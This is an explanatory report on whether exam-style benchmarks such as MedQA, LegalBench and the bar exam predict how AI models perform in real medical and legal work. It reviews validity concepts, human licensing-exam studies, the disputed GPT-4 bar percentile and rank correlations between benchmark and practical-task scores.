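# Do benchmark scores predict how AI models perform in legal and medical work?

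## What exam-style benchmarks test, and what it means to predict performance

A large language model (from here on, a model) is an AI system, trained on text, that answers questions and writes documents. Lawyers use models to research points of law and draft contracts, doctors use them to write up visits and check treatments, and the public asks them for legal and medical advice. People choosing a model, or deciding whether to allow one, often start with its benchmark scores. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule, so anyone can run two models on it and compare the results.

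The best-known benchmarks in medicine and law resemble exams, with short, usually multiple-choice questions that each have one answer marked as correct. Many come from exams that people must pass to practise. Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity*, reviewed the 100 most cited papers on medical models from the preceding five years and found that 60% used public benchmarks of this kind to test their models. Models now score near the top of several of them. Whether these scores predict how well a model summarises a case, reads a patient's record or advises a client depends first on what the questions contain.

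### The question sets

MedQA is the most widely used medical benchmark. Jin, Pan and colleagues (2020), in *What Disease does this Patient Have?*, collected its 12,723 English questions from real and mock versions of the US Medical Licensing Examination. Some questions ask for a single fact, while others describe a patient in a paragraph and ask for the most likely diagnosis, the best treatment or the next test. Each question has four options, so random guessing scores about 25%. The best system Jin and colleagues tested scored 36.7%.

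*MedMCQA* (Pal, Umapathi and Sankarasubbu, 2022) is larger, and its questions are much shorter. It contains 193,155 questions, averaging about 13 words each, from Indian entrance exams for postgraduate medical training and from mock tests. It excludes questions that rely on an image or a table and questions without a single best answer. The paper's best system scored 47%, against about 90% for the top human candidates.

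A third source is MMLU, a general test of 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, introduced by Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*. Its medical subjects include anatomy, clinical knowledge and professional medicine. The professional medicine section uses practice questions for the US medical licensing exam, on which a candidate at the 95th percentile scores about 87%. Hendrycks and colleagues chose multiple choice because there was no standard way to score free text. Sayed and Schuldt (2025), in *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall*, list three medical leaderboards (Open Medical-LLM, MIRAGE and ClinicBench) that all use MedQA, MedMCQA and MMLU, so these leaderboards largely rank models by exam performance.

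In law, early tests of models borrowed the Uniform Bar Exam, which most US states use to license lawyers and which OpenAI reported in 2023 that its GPT-4 model had passed. The multiple-choice part of the exam describes a dispute in a paragraph and offers four outcomes, each with a reason. Guha, Nyarko and colleagues (2023), in *LegalBench*, objected that such exams do not always represent what lawyers want models for, and that earlier benchmarks treated anything involving legal text as "legal reasoning". They put together 162 tasks from 36 sources, many of them contributed by lawyers, and sorted them by the steps that American law schools teach:

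- In issue-spotting tasks the model reads, for example, a post from an online legal advice forum and decides whether it raises a question of welfare law.
- Rule-recall tasks require it to state a legal rule or say where the rule appears.
- In rule-conclusion tasks it receives both the rule and the facts, and gives the outcome. Rule-application uses the same tasks but has the model explain itself, and an answer guide sets out the inferences a good explanation contains.
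- Interpretation tasks, which make up nearly three quarters of the benchmark, mostly concern whether a clause in a contract or policy has some property.
- In rhetorical tasks the model identifies what a passage of legal argument does, such as defining a term.

Most LegalBench tasks require very short answers. Only two answers are possible in 112 of them, and only seven require free text. Guha and colleagues acknowledge the limitations of this design. LegalBench has no long documents because most models could take in only a few pages when the project began. CUAD, a collection of contracts used as one of its sources, originally required a system to find the relevant clauses in a whole contract, but the LegalBench version supplies the clause and requires only a yes or no. The benchmark also avoids questions on which "reasonable minds may differ" and leans heavily towards American law and contracts.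 It tests each step separately, whereas a lawyer has to work through one set of facts from issue to conclusion.

### What the questions leave out

The table sets an invented question of each kind beside a piece of work from the same field.

| Kind | Invented question (keyed answer) | Work in the same field | What the question leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | A man of 58 has sudden tearing chest pain that spreads to his back. Blood pressure is 180/100 in the right arm and 140/85 in the left. Likeliest diagnosis: heart attack, aortic dissection, pericarditis or lung clot? (Aortic dissection) | An emergency doctor sees a man who says he has pulled a muscle in his back. | Suspecting something worse, and measuring both arms |
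| MedMCQA | Lack of which vitamin causes scurvy: A, B12, C or D? (C) | A doctor reads six years of notes on a woman with bleeding gums who takes a blood thinner. | A long record with several possible causes in it |
| MMLU anatomy | Which nerve does carpal tunnel syndrome compress: median, ulnar, radial or axillary? (Median) | A family doctor answers the message "my hand goes dead at night, is that bad?" | An unclear request, and a reader who will act on the reply |
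| Bar exam | Owner agrees by phone to sell Buyer a house, then backs out. Buyer has paid nothing and has not moved in. Can Buyer enforce the deal? Four options. (No, because a contract to sell land must be in writing) | A lawyer reads 200 texts and emails between buyer and seller and advises whether to sue. | Whether one of the messages counts as a signed writing, and what a lawsuit would cost |
| LegalBench, issue | "My landlord kept my deposit." Does this raise a housing issue? (Yes) | A legal aid worker interviews the tenant. | The eviction notice that the tenant did not think to mention |
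| LegalBench, rule | How long does a defendant usually have to answer a complaint in US federal court? (21 days from service) | A lawyer works out a client's deadline from the court file. | A dispute over the date of service |
| LegalBench, conclusion | Federal courts can hear state-law claims above $75,000 between citizens of different states. Ana of Ohio sues Ben of Ohio for $90,000. Does this rule let the court hear the case? (No) | A lawyer chooses a court for a client who divides the year between two states. | Which state the client counts as a citizen of |
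| LegalBench, interpretation | "Either party may end this agreement on 30 days' written notice." Must the party give a reason? (No) | A lawyer tells a company whether it can leave an 80-page supply contract by June. | Other clauses and later amendments that change this one |
| LegalBench, rhetoric | "We no longer follow Smith v. Jones." Does the sentence overrule a case? (Yes) | A lawyer checks that a precedent still holds before citing it. | Finding that sentence, in a judgment nobody has pointed out |

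The writer of the chest-pain question has already done much of the doctor's job by deciding that blood pressure should be taken twice and including only the two numbers that matter. Alaa and colleagues measured part of the difference between exam questions and clinical practice by comparing MedQA with notes from a large academic medical centre. The notes contained far more medical concepts per patient, many of them irrelevant to the decision at hand, and MedQA emphasised diagnosis over treatment.

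Exam-style benchmarks also leave out whole areas of work. *Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM* (2026) lists 121 tasks, checked by 29 clinicians, including discharge instructions, billing codes and letters asking an insurer to approve a treatment. Of the healthcare evaluations it cites, 64% focused mainly on exams and diagnosis, and only 5% used real patient records.

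Even a short free-text question can be ambiguous. One LegalBench item asks where the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure describe notice requirements. The answer key lists Rule 4, which covers the notice that starts a lawsuit, and an answer that put Rule 5 first and mentioned Rule 4 only later scored zero. If a colleague had put the same question to a junior lawyer, the junior lawyer could have asked which notice the colleague meant.

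### Scores in 2026

Vals AI, a company that tests models, published its last MedQA ranking on 16 April 2026. OpenAI's o1 came first with 96.52%, and nine models scored within half a point of one another. The order of those nine means very little, because Vals AI used 2,000 questions, which gives a score of 96.5% a margin of roughly 0.8 points either way from chance alone. o1 dates from 2024, and no later model on the list had beaten it. The benchmark is saturated, meaning the leading models all score too close to the maximum for it to separate them. Vals AI has stopped running MedQA on new releases.

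Average scores across a wider range of models are lower. *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) tested 61 models, many of them small, and reported mean scores of 78.4% on MedQA and 65.6% on MedMCQA. On MedXpertQA, a much harder set of medical questions, the mean was about 24%. Harder questions can therefore leave more room for scores to improve, but they still measure exam performance.

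LegalBench scores have levelled off at a lower figure. On 13 October 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led Vals AI's *LegalBench* ranking of 151 models with 88.56%, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 with 88.51% and Google's Gemini 4 Argon with 88.30%. The model in fiftieth place scored 83.76%. In notes dated 1 October, Vals AI called the overall score "largely saturated" and pointed instead to differences between task types: the best models score about 92% on issue-spotting and conclusions, and at most 84% on rhetoric. The remaining errors may not all be failures of legal reasoning, because some keyed answers, like the one on notice, are open to argument.

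### Construct validity and predictive validity

Researchers who study benchmarks have borrowed the terms "construct validity" and "predictive validity" from psychology. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability its makers say it measures. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 articles on model benchmarks, points out that a high score may be irrelevant or misleading when construct validity is low. Predictive validity is the degree to which a score forecasts something else that matters, such as performance on the job. For example, a depression questionnaire has construct validity if people's scores differ because their depression differs, and not because some of them sleep badly for other reasons. It has predictive validity if high scorers go on to have more depressive episodes.

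Many psychologists now treat successful prediction as one kind of evidence for construct validity. The two are still worth distinguishing, because a benchmark can predict performance well but have little construct validity, or the reverse.

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the resulting rankings. Two "reasoning" benchmarks often ranked models no more alike than a reasoning and a "knowledge" benchmark did, although they should have if the two labels referred to different abilities. In some cases, benchmarks with the same format, such as multiple choice, agreed more closely than benchmarks meant to measure the same ability. A test labelled "legal reasoning" may likewise mostly measure general ability or skill at multiple choice. It would then have poor construct validity, meaning that it doesn't measure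 the ability it is supposed to, but its scores could still predict performance in legal work quite well if that work mostly requires general ability.

A test might also measure a model's medical knowledge accurately but predict little about its performance at work, if its mistakes there come from overlooking a line on page 30 of a record. Scores also reflect factors unrelated to knowledge or performance at work. Warner and colleagues found in early runs that models sometimes chose the right option but lost the mark for writing it in the wrong format, and they had to rebuild their grading to prevent this.

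### Ranking, level and effect

"Do benchmark scores predict performance?" covers three questions. Much of the disagreement about exam scores arises because people use evidence about one of these questions to answer another.

**Ranking: does the higher-scoring model do the better work?** Evidence on this comes from running many models on both a benchmark and some practical task, then comparing the two orders. The usual measure is a rank correlation called Spearman's rho. For *n* models without ties, where *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks,

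ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)).

It equals 1 when the orders match, −1 when one reverses the other, and about 0 when they are unrelated.

Alaa and colleagues ran a small trial of this sort. They matched each MedQA question to ten hospital notes in which the doctor's plan contained the same drug or diagnosis as the correct answer, and tested seven models on both. GPT-4 scored 0.71 on MedQA and 0.28 on the real cases. Meta's Llama 3 scored only 0.54 on MedQA but had the highest score on the real cases, 0.48. The researchers describe the overall correlation as modest, but rho for the seven pairs of scores is about zero. Seven models are too few for a firm conclusion, and all of them are now old. GPT-4 also often gave no answer on the hospital notes, which lowered its score for reasons that may have little to do with medical knowledge.

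Predicting the **level** of performance means telling from a model's score whether its work is good enough. A perfect ranking would not show this. If every model lost 40 points on moving from exam questions to patients' records, their order would stay the same and rho would be 1, but the best of them might be unfit for use. All seven models in the hospital comparison lost accuracy on patients' records. A correct exam answer was also little guide to accuracy on the matching patients. GPT-4 was right on 29% of the cases matched to questions it had answered correctly, compared with 28% overall.

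Judging a model's level of performance requires deciding what counts as good enough for a particular task. An error rate that is tolerable when sorting documents may be intolerable when setting a drug dose. The result also depends on the scoring rule. Work-based benchmarks, such as the Legal Agent Benchmark from the legal software company Harvey, use tasks that imitate professional work or come from it. They often score answers with a rubric, a list of criteria written in advance. In Vals AI's *Legal Research Bench*, an answer counts only if it meets every item on its rubric, about nine on average, and the best model passes 55.77% of questions. If meeting each item were independent of meeting the others, a model that met about 94% of items would pass about 56% of questions. The same work could therefore be reported as scoring 94% or 56%, and a law firm could not tell from either figure whether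 it can use a memo the model wrote.

**Effect** is whether people achieve more when they use the model. Good output does not guarantee this, because the result also depends on what people do with it. Suppose a model reaches the right diagnosis in 90% of cases and a doctor working alone in 85%, and their mistakes are unrelated. A doctor who could always tell which of them was right would reach 98.5%. One who always chose the wrong diagnosis when they disagreed would fall to 76.5%, and one who ignored the model would stay at 85%.

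Patients and clients may also leave out a fact that determines the answer, or misread a correct reply. Checking a draft can take as long as writing one. Whether a model helps also depends on what would have happened without it, so a tenant with no lawyer may benefit from a model that a law firm would have good reason to reject.

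## What licensing exams predict about people, and whether that carries over to models

People trust exam scores for models largely because they trust them for doctors and lawyers. Few patients know their doctor's score on the US Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE), the exam on which many MedQA questions are based, but they count on the doctor having passed. To test whether this trust is justified, researchers have linked scores to what happened later in practice.

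### Doctors' scores and their patients' survival

The best-known evidence comes from Norcini and colleagues (2014), who examined 60,958 Pennsylvania hospital stays for heart attack or heart failure, all under doctors who had graduated from medical schools abroad. They compared patient deaths with the doctors' scores on Step 2 CK, the USMLE's test of clinical knowledge. After they adjusted for how ill the patients were and for differences between doctors and between hospitals, each extra point was associated with 0.2% lower mortality, and each standard deviation (about 20 points) with about 4% lower mortality.

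Norcini, Grabovsky and colleagues followed this with *The Associations Between United States Medical Licensing Examination Performance and Outcomes of Patient Care* (2024), which covered 196,881 hospital stays for five conditions and included doctors who had trained in the United States. They averaged each doctor's scores across the exam's three steps. An average score one standard deviation higher was associated with 5.51% lower odds of the patient dying in hospital.

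Abulela, Jurich and colleagues (2025), in *Are Physicians' USMLE Scores Associated With Patient Mortality?*, reanalysed the same data with a method that separates the doctor's part in an outcome from the hospital's. Across 150,907 patients and 1,744 doctors, a score one standard deviation higher was associated with 6% lower odds of death (margin of error 1% to 11%). About 2.7% of these patients died, and 6% lower odds would reduce that to about 2.5%, or one to two fewer deaths per thousand patients. That would matter a great deal across a health system, but it is little help to a patient choosing between two doctors. Differences between doctors accounted for only about 5% of the variation in mortality, so no test of doctors could have predicted deaths well here.

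The true link may be stronger than these figures suggest, because the studies include only people who scored well enough to get a licence. But some of the link may have nothing to do with what doctors know. Higher scorers may get jobs in hospitals with more nurses or specialists, which Abulela and colleagues could not measure, and researchers cannot assign exam scores at random to find out. Both recent studies also come from the National Board of Medical Examiners, which helps run the exam and controls access to its scores.

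There is some support from Britain, where *Fitness to practise sanctions in UK doctors are predicted by poor performance* linked poor results in postgraduate medical exams to later sanctions against doctors.

### Bar exams, discipline and good lawyering

The evidence on lawyers is weaker, partly because legal work rarely has an outcome as clear as a patient's death. Most researchers have instead looked at whether lawyers were professionally disciplined.

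Anderson and Muller (2019), in *The High Cost of Lowering the Bar*, collected the public records of 240,707 California lawyers. They did not have the lawyers' bar exam scores, so they estimated them from the typical score at each lawyer's law school on the LSAT, the law school admission test. They used these estimates to predict a lawyer's chance of being disciplined over a 35-year career. The predicted chance was 3.7% for a lawyer with the average score of people who pass on their first attempt, and 8.8% for one who only just reached California's pass mark of 1440. For a lawyer scoring 1330, a pass mark that law school deans had proposed, it was 19%, although Anderson and Muller accept that the true figure could be nearer 15%.

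Since every graduate of a school gets the same estimated score, these predictions mostly compare law schools. Anderson and Muller therefore checked them against the month each lawyer joined the bar. Nearly all lawyers who join in December passed on their first attempt, while more than half of those who join in June have failed before. After 35 years, 4.7% of the December group had a disciplinary record, compared with 9.1% of the June group.

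Patton (2017), in *144 is not the answer*, objected that this does not show low scores cause misconduct. Anderson and Muller agree and suggest other explanations. Graduates of less prestigious schools may earn less, and may more often practise alone, where they handle clients' money.

Other researchers have found no link between bar exams and discipline. *Examining the California Cut Score* (2020) compared up to 48 US jurisdictions and found no relationship between the pass mark and the rate of discipline. Anderson and Muller had already rejected such comparisons because states differ in how they investigate and punish lawyers. Markovic (2022) avoided that problem by studying only one state. Wisconsin lets graduates of its own law schools practise without taking a bar exam, and Markovic found that they faced public discipline at the same rate as Wisconsin lawyers who had taken one. The two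 groups went to different law schools, so the exam is not the only difference between them, but the result still counts against the view that the exam protects clients.

Discipline is also a blunt measure of competence. In Anderson and Muller's data, 97.3% of lawyers had no public record of it, and they cannot all have been equally good. Shultz and Zedeck measured competence more directly in *Predicting Lawyer Effectiveness*. They drew up a list of 26 skills from interviews and surveys of lawyers, including writing, negotiating and listening, and then had supervisors and peers rate about 1,100 law graduates on them. They tested the LSAT rather than the bar exam. LSAT scores correlated at 0.42 with first-year law school grades but predicted only eight of the 26 skills. The highest of those eight correlations was 0.15, and two were negative. For example, Shultz and Zedeck report in *Better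 Predictors of Effective Lawyering* that people with higher grades and test scores tended to be worse at networking and business development. A questionnaire about people's past experience predicted the skills better, with correlations in the 0.2s and 0.3s for 24 of them.

In *Putting the Bar to the Test*, Scott, Goggin and colleagues (2024) tested the bar exam against the same 26 skills. They compared the first-attempt scores of 524 new Nevada lawyers with ratings from supervisors, peers and judges. Lawyers who scored one standard deviation higher on the exam received ratings 2% higher from supervisors and 4% higher from judges, but their ratings from peers did not differ. Scott and colleagues concluded that the exam does not meaningfully predict effective lawyering.

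That may be a little harsh, because first-attempt results explained up to 12% of the variation in ratings, depending on who gave them. The 12% figure corresponds to a correlation of about 0.35, more than twice the highest correlation for the LSAT. Everyone in the sample eventually passed, so the sample again can't show any difference between people who pass and people who never do. On the other hand, the lawyers chose their own raters, probably not at random.

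### The argument from people to models

Even a good exam covers only part of a job. Merritt, Curcio and Kaufman, in *Enhancing the Validity and Fairness of Lawyer Licensing*, point out that a two-day written exam cannot test whether someone can counsel a client, investigate facts or negotiate. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, adds that the Uniform Bar Exam does not test the law of any particular state. Anyone who treats a pass as a sign of readiness for practice is relying on an argument like this:

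1. The exam tests some of the skills that the job requires.
2. Candidates who have those skills usually have the others too.
3. This candidate did well on the exam.
4. So this candidate probably has the other skills too.

Step 2 is fairly safe for new doctors because they have spent years in medical school, where they examined patients while a senior doctor watched. The exam doesn't need to test whether they can take a history from a frightened patient, since their teachers have already seen them do it.

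For a model, step 2 needs separate support. Its training text may include the exam questions and their answers, and a later section covers experiments that test for this. Even a model that has never seen the questions has absorbed so much legal text that, as Martínez puts it, it can effectively take a closed-book exam "open-book". A person who can recall thousands of medical facts has probably studied medicine for years, and most people who do that also meet patients. A model can learn the same facts without ever dealing with a patient.

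Models also lack most of the supervised practice that trainees get. A trainee doctor who forgets to ask about allergies will learn of the mistake from a senior doctor or from the patient's reaction. Developers can pay doctors and lawyers to grade a model's answers during training, which is a form of supervision. But a MedQA score doesn't show how the developer trained the model, whereas a medical licence guarantees that its holder has had clinical training. If, as Markovic's Wisconsin result suggests, lawyers with the training but no exam cause no more trouble than lawyers with both, the training may matter more than the exam, and a model that has only passed the exam lacks that training.

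Whether these findings carry over to models also depends on why exam scores are predictive for people. Anderson and Muller defend their findings by arguing that a licensing board can use a predictor without understanding it, since lower scorers get into more trouble whatever the reason. That defence holds only for human candidates. If lower-scoring lawyers face more discipline because they work alone, are short of money and have access to clients' accounts, the pattern has no bearing on a model, which has no financial needs of its own.

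A model's exam score still has some value. Abilities are correlated in models, as they are in people, so a model that does well on one benchmark usually does well on others, as the next section discusses. This is because more computing power and better training data improve many skills at once. A model that often picks the wrong drug from four options is unlikely to do better when it has to choose a drug for a real patient without being given options.

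The improvements can be very uneven, though. Martínez compares the percentiles OpenAI reported for GPT-4 and its predecessor, GPT-3.5. GPT-4 was 80 percentile points higher on the bar exam, 40 higher on the LSAT and 36 higher on the verbal section of the GRE, a test for graduate school applicants. It was no higher on the GRE's writing section.

Correlations across models are also more useful for ranking models than for predicting how well a particular one will perform. A pass mark is useful for people because licensing boards have decades of experience with doctors and lawyers who scored just above it. That experience doesn't show how a model with the same score will perform, so judging that requires evidence from models doing legal or medical work.

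### GPT-4's bar exam result

The best-known comparison between a model and human candidates dates from March 2023, when OpenAI announced that GPT-4 had passed a simulated Uniform Bar Exam with a score around the top 10% of test takers. Newer models overtook GPT-4 long ago, but the dispute over its score shows how much such a result depends on which people the model is compared with.

Daniel Martin Katz, Michael James Bommarito and two colleagues at the legal AI company Casetext had run the test. ABA Journal's *Latest version of ChatGPT aces bar exam with score nearing 90th percentile* reported a score of 297, well above the 273 that Arizona required. The percentile is disputed, although everyone accepts that 297 is a pass. The organisation that writes the exam publishes no percentiles, so the researchers used a chart from the Illinois exam of February 2019. Most people who sit the exam in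 February failed it in July, and they score much lower than other candidates.

Martínez worked out where GPT-4 would stand in other groups:

| Compared with | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates in Illinois (the original claim) | about 90th | not given | not given |
| July candidates | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| People who passed | 45th or 48th | 69th | 15th |

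The figures for July candidates come from another Illinois chart. For first-time candidates, Martínez assumed that scores follow a bell curve and estimated its average and spread, largely from official data. Martínez then removed everyone below the pass mark to get the figures for people who passed. For that group, the paper reports both the 45th and the 48th percentile as the overall result.

Katz and Bommarito rejected the re-analysis. They told Reuters (*Stellar or so-so?*, 2023) that their estimate was conservative because they had left out GPT-4's high essay scores and had used results from before the pandemic, which may have set back later students. Neither point addresses the objection that most February candidates have failed before.

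GPT-4's answers are the same in every row of the table, but its rank falls from the top tenth to about the middle. For a law firm comparing GPT-4 with lawyers, the bottom row is the relevant one, since people who fail the bar exam usually cannot practise. That row also suggests that step 2 of the argument fails for GPT-4. From the multiple-choice score alone, the firm would have expected GPT-4 to be a better-than-average lawyer. On the essays, which include tasks much closer to legal work, about 85% of the people who passed did better than GPT-4.

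Some human candidates also have lopsided results. The essay figures are less certain than the others because Martínez, who reproduced GPT-4's multiple-choice score, found several problems with how the original researchers had graded the essays.

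## Correlations between benchmark scores and practical performance across models

A single model's exam result, such as GPT-4's on the bar exam, cannot show whether exam scores predict practical work. For that, researchers need to compare the order of several models on the exam with their order on the work, usually with Spearman's rho (ρ), the rank correlation introduced in the first section. Suppose that five models sit an exam and that lawyers then rate one memo from each model out of 10:

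| Model | Exam score | Exam rank | Memo rating | Memo rank | Difference in rank (*d*) | *d*² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 92% | 1 | 7.1 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| B | 88% | 2 | 8.0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 81% | 3 | 6.5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 74% | 4 | 4.0 | 5 | −1 | 1 |
| E | 60% | 5 | 5.2 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

The last column adds up to 4, so ρ = 1 − (6 × 4) / (5 × 24) = 0.8. Only the order of the models affects ρ, so it would still be 0.8 if model E had scored 20% on the exam instead of 60%. With so few models, one odd result can change ρ greatly. If model A had written the worst memo and the other four had kept their exam order, ρ would be 0.

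### Medical benchmarks and clinical tasks

*Questioning Our Questions* (Kim and Yoon, 2025) provides the main evidence in medicine. It reviews 168 studies, published between January 2023 and January 2025, that each tested at least three models on the same clinical task. Together, the studies contain 702 evaluations of 85 models. For each task, it compares the models' ranking with their ranking on MedQA and 14 other benchmarks. It then averages the rank correlations (ρ), giving more weight to tasks with more test cases.

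MedQA had the highest average correlation, 0.59. Its reported Kendall's tau was 0.52. Kendall's tau is the share of pairs of models that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, so 0.52 corresponds to 76% of pairs in the same order and 24% in opposite orders. When two models attempted the same clinical task, the one with the higher MedQA score therefore did better about three times in four, whereas a coin toss would pick the better model half the time.

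The result varied a lot by type of task. The third column below shows the published tau values as percentages, converted in the same way.

| Clinical tasks | ρ with MedQA | Pairs that MedQA orders correctly | Number of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment | 0.80 | about 87% | 5 |
| Clinical knowledge | 0.70 | about 82% | 25 |
| Diagnosis | 0.70 | about 81% | 26 |
| Answering patients | 0.52 | about 72% | 7 |
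| Overall management | 0.48 | about 73% | 14 |
| Information extraction | 0.28 | about 60% | 13 |
| *All tasks marked as multiple choice* | 0.60 | about 77% | 69 |
| *All tasks rated by people* | 0.55 | about 75% | 25 |

MedQA scores best predicted performance on tasks that resemble MedQA. The correlation was 0.76 for clinical tasks that used specialist board exam questions and 0.54 for those that used case descriptions. MedQA scores were only slightly better than chance at predicting how well models find particular facts in a clinical text. This is a serious weakness, because much of the work hospitals want models for begins with reading a patient's record.

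The last two rows are more encouraging for MedQA. Its correlations with other multiple-choice results and with clinical experts' ratings of written answers differed by only 0.05. The first correlation should have been much higher than the second if MedQA scores mostly reflected skill at multiple choice.

### School arithmetic as a predictor

Six of the study's 15 benchmarks are not specific to medicine, including GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems for schoolchildren, and HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises. GSM8K scores correlated with clinical performance at 0.54 and HumanEval scores at 0.52. Scores on MedMCQA, whose questions are all medical, also correlated at 0.54, so they predicted these models' clinical performance about as well as the arithmetic scores did.

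The most likely explanation is that all these tests partly measure the same general ability, so any test that separates strong models from weak ones will predict clinical performance to some extent. Other figures in the study fit this. MedQA and GSM8K scores correlated at about 0.91 across the 51 models that had both. MedQA's average correlation was also slightly higher with the general benchmarks (0.87) than with the other medical ones (0.81).

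Kim and Yoon found that the models in their study with extra training on medical text did not do substantially better in clinical evaluations than general models of similar size. They suggest that such models may fit the style of their training questions too closely. If MedQA scores predict clinical performance mainly because they track general ability, training a model on exam questions may raise its score without improving its clinical work.

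Medical knowledge may still matter, because models with better general ability have usually also learned more medicine from their training text, and a correlation cannot separate the two. Not all general benchmarks predicted well. MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, had a correlation of only 0.42. But the correlation for PubMedQA, whose questions are about the abstracts of medical research papers, was even lower at 0.39, so a medical benchmark is not necessarily a better predictor.

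### Weaknesses in the medical evidence

Kim and Yoon overstate their study's outcomes by describing them as real-world clinical performance. Two thirds of the 702 evaluations used multiple-choice questions, 39% took their questions from board exams or quizzes, and the "clinical vignettes" include cases generated by a language model. The study therefore largely measures how well one medical test predicts another. Its estimate that GPT-4 matched or exceeded the average medical professional also rests largely on exam-like questions.

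About 42% of the medical benchmark scores are also estimates. They were missing from the published sources, so the researchers filled them in from each model's results on other medical benchmarks. When they tested this method by hiding some of the known scores, the estimates were off by about two points on average. Without the estimated scores, MedQA's correlation barely changed, at 0.60, but MedQA fell to third place behind two medical subjects from MMLU. The correlation for MMLU's anatomy test rose from 0.30 to 0.54. The overall finding of a moderate correlation therefore looks solid, but the claim that MedQA is the best predictor does not.

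The identity of some models is uncertain because many of the original papers did not specify which version of a commercial model they used. In those cases, the researchers assumed it was the newest version available a few months before each paper came out.

The most serious difficulty is that the average task compared only 3.6 models. With three models, ρ can take just four values:

| Order in the clinical task of the models ranked 1, 2, 3 on the exam | Sum of *d*² | ρ |
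|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 2, 1, 3 or 1, 3, 2 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 2, 3, 1 or 3, 1, 2 | 6 | −0.5 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 8 | −1 |

An exam with no connection to the task would still give a ρ of 0.5 or more half the time. Averaging over many tasks removes much of this noise, but the study's breakdowns cover only 94 of the 195 tasks the researchers collected. By a rough estimate, chance alone could move an average over 94 such small comparisons by about 0.1 in either direction, and the average for the 13 information-extraction tasks by about 0.3. The low figure for information extraction is plausible and fits what exam questions leave out, but a larger study would need to confirm it. The gap of 0.05 between MedQA and GSM8K is too small to rely on.

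Comparing only a few models per task also lowers the average ρ. If a benchmark orders 76% of pairs correctly and each task compares only two models, ρ is 1 in 76% of tasks and −1 in the rest, which averages 0.52. If each task compared many models and scores were normally distributed, the same 76% would give a ρ of about 0.71, because most of the misordered pairs would be close in rank and would reduce ρ very little. Kim and Yoon emphasise that MedQA's 0.59 is well below the correlations between benchmarks. However, each of those correlations is calculated from dozens of models, so part of the gap is due to the number of models compared.

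This also helps explain why Alaa and colleagues found a ρ of about zero in their comparison of MedQA with hospital notes, described in the first section. They had only seven models, and if the true ρ were 0.6, a sample of that size could easily produce anything from about −0.3 to 0.9.

Finally, the study includes no reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The leading models of 2026 are all reasoning models, so the correlation among them may differ from the one found for GPT-4 and its contemporaries.

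### Correlations from three models

Very few makers of medical benchmarks check whether their scores predict clinical performance. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, assessed 56 medical benchmarks against the 46 MedCheck criteria, one of which is evidence of a link with clinical performance. Only one benchmark had such evidence, and it was preliminary.

The researchers then tried to show that benchmarks with higher MedCheck scores are better predictors. They tested three models on 100 cases from the JAMA Clinical Challenge, a series of case quizzes in a medical journal, and compared the results with the models' scores on three benchmarks. BRIDGE, which uses text from clinical practice, had the highest MedCheck score of these benchmarks. The correlations in the last row are Pearson's *r*, which is calculated from scores rather than ranks.

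| Model | BRIDGE | MedQA | COGNET-MD | JAMA cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53% | 85% | 91% | 75% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 53% | 77% | 81% | 73% |
| Qwen2.5 | 51% | 66% | 69% | 57% |
| *Correlation with JAMA cases* | 0.995 | 0.946 | 0.932 | |

Three models are too few to make correlations this high conclusive. If a benchmark were unrelated to performance on the JAMA cases, three models would still produce a correlation at least as strong as 0.946, in either direction, about one time in five. GPT-4o beat Gemini by only two cases out of 100, and the result for BRIDGE depends on a difference of two percentage points between Qwen and the others.

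Using ranks instead of scores moves BRIDGE from first to last of the three benchmarks. MedQA and COGNET-MD put the three models in the same order as the JAMA cases, so each has a ρ of 1. Two models tie for first place on BRIDGE, which lowers its ρ to 0.87. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a similar analysis of safety in the same paper is exploratory because it has a sample of three, and the same caution applies here.

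### LegalBench and Harvey's legal tasks

There is less evidence for law, but two public rankings from Vals AI allow a simple check. *HLAB-Vals-1.1*, dated 19 November 2026, ranks 44 models on tasks from Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark. Each task requires a model to produce legal documents from a set of files, and the model passes only if it meets every criterion. The other ranking, dated 13 October 2026, uses LegalBench, a collection of mostly short-answer tasks from Guha and colleagues. Eleven models appear under exactly the same name in both rankings. The ranks and correlation below were calculated for this report from those figures, and Vals AI has not published them.

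| Model | LegalBench score | Rank | Harvey tasks passed | Rank | *d*² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 88.30% | 1 | 27.08% | 1 | 0 |
| Wonder Full | 87.42% | 2 | 23.33% | 2 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 86.99% | 3 | 12.08% | 6 | 9 |
| Kimi K3 | 86.21% | 4 | 12.92% | 5 | 1 |
| GLM 5.3 | 84.84% | 5 | 14.58% | 4 | 1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 84.39% | 6 | 18.33% | 3 | 9 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 83.93% | 7 | 10.42% | 8 | 1 |
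| Hy4 Preview | 83.76% | 8 | 8.75% | 9 | 1 |
| Inkling Small | 82.99% | 9 | 2.92% | 11 | 4 |
| Inkling | 82.95% | 10 | 3.75% | 10 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 | 82.36% | 11 | 10.83% | 7 | 16 |

The values of *d*² add up to 42, so

ρ = 1 − (6 × 42) / (11 × 120) = 1 − 252 / 1,320 ≈ 0.81.

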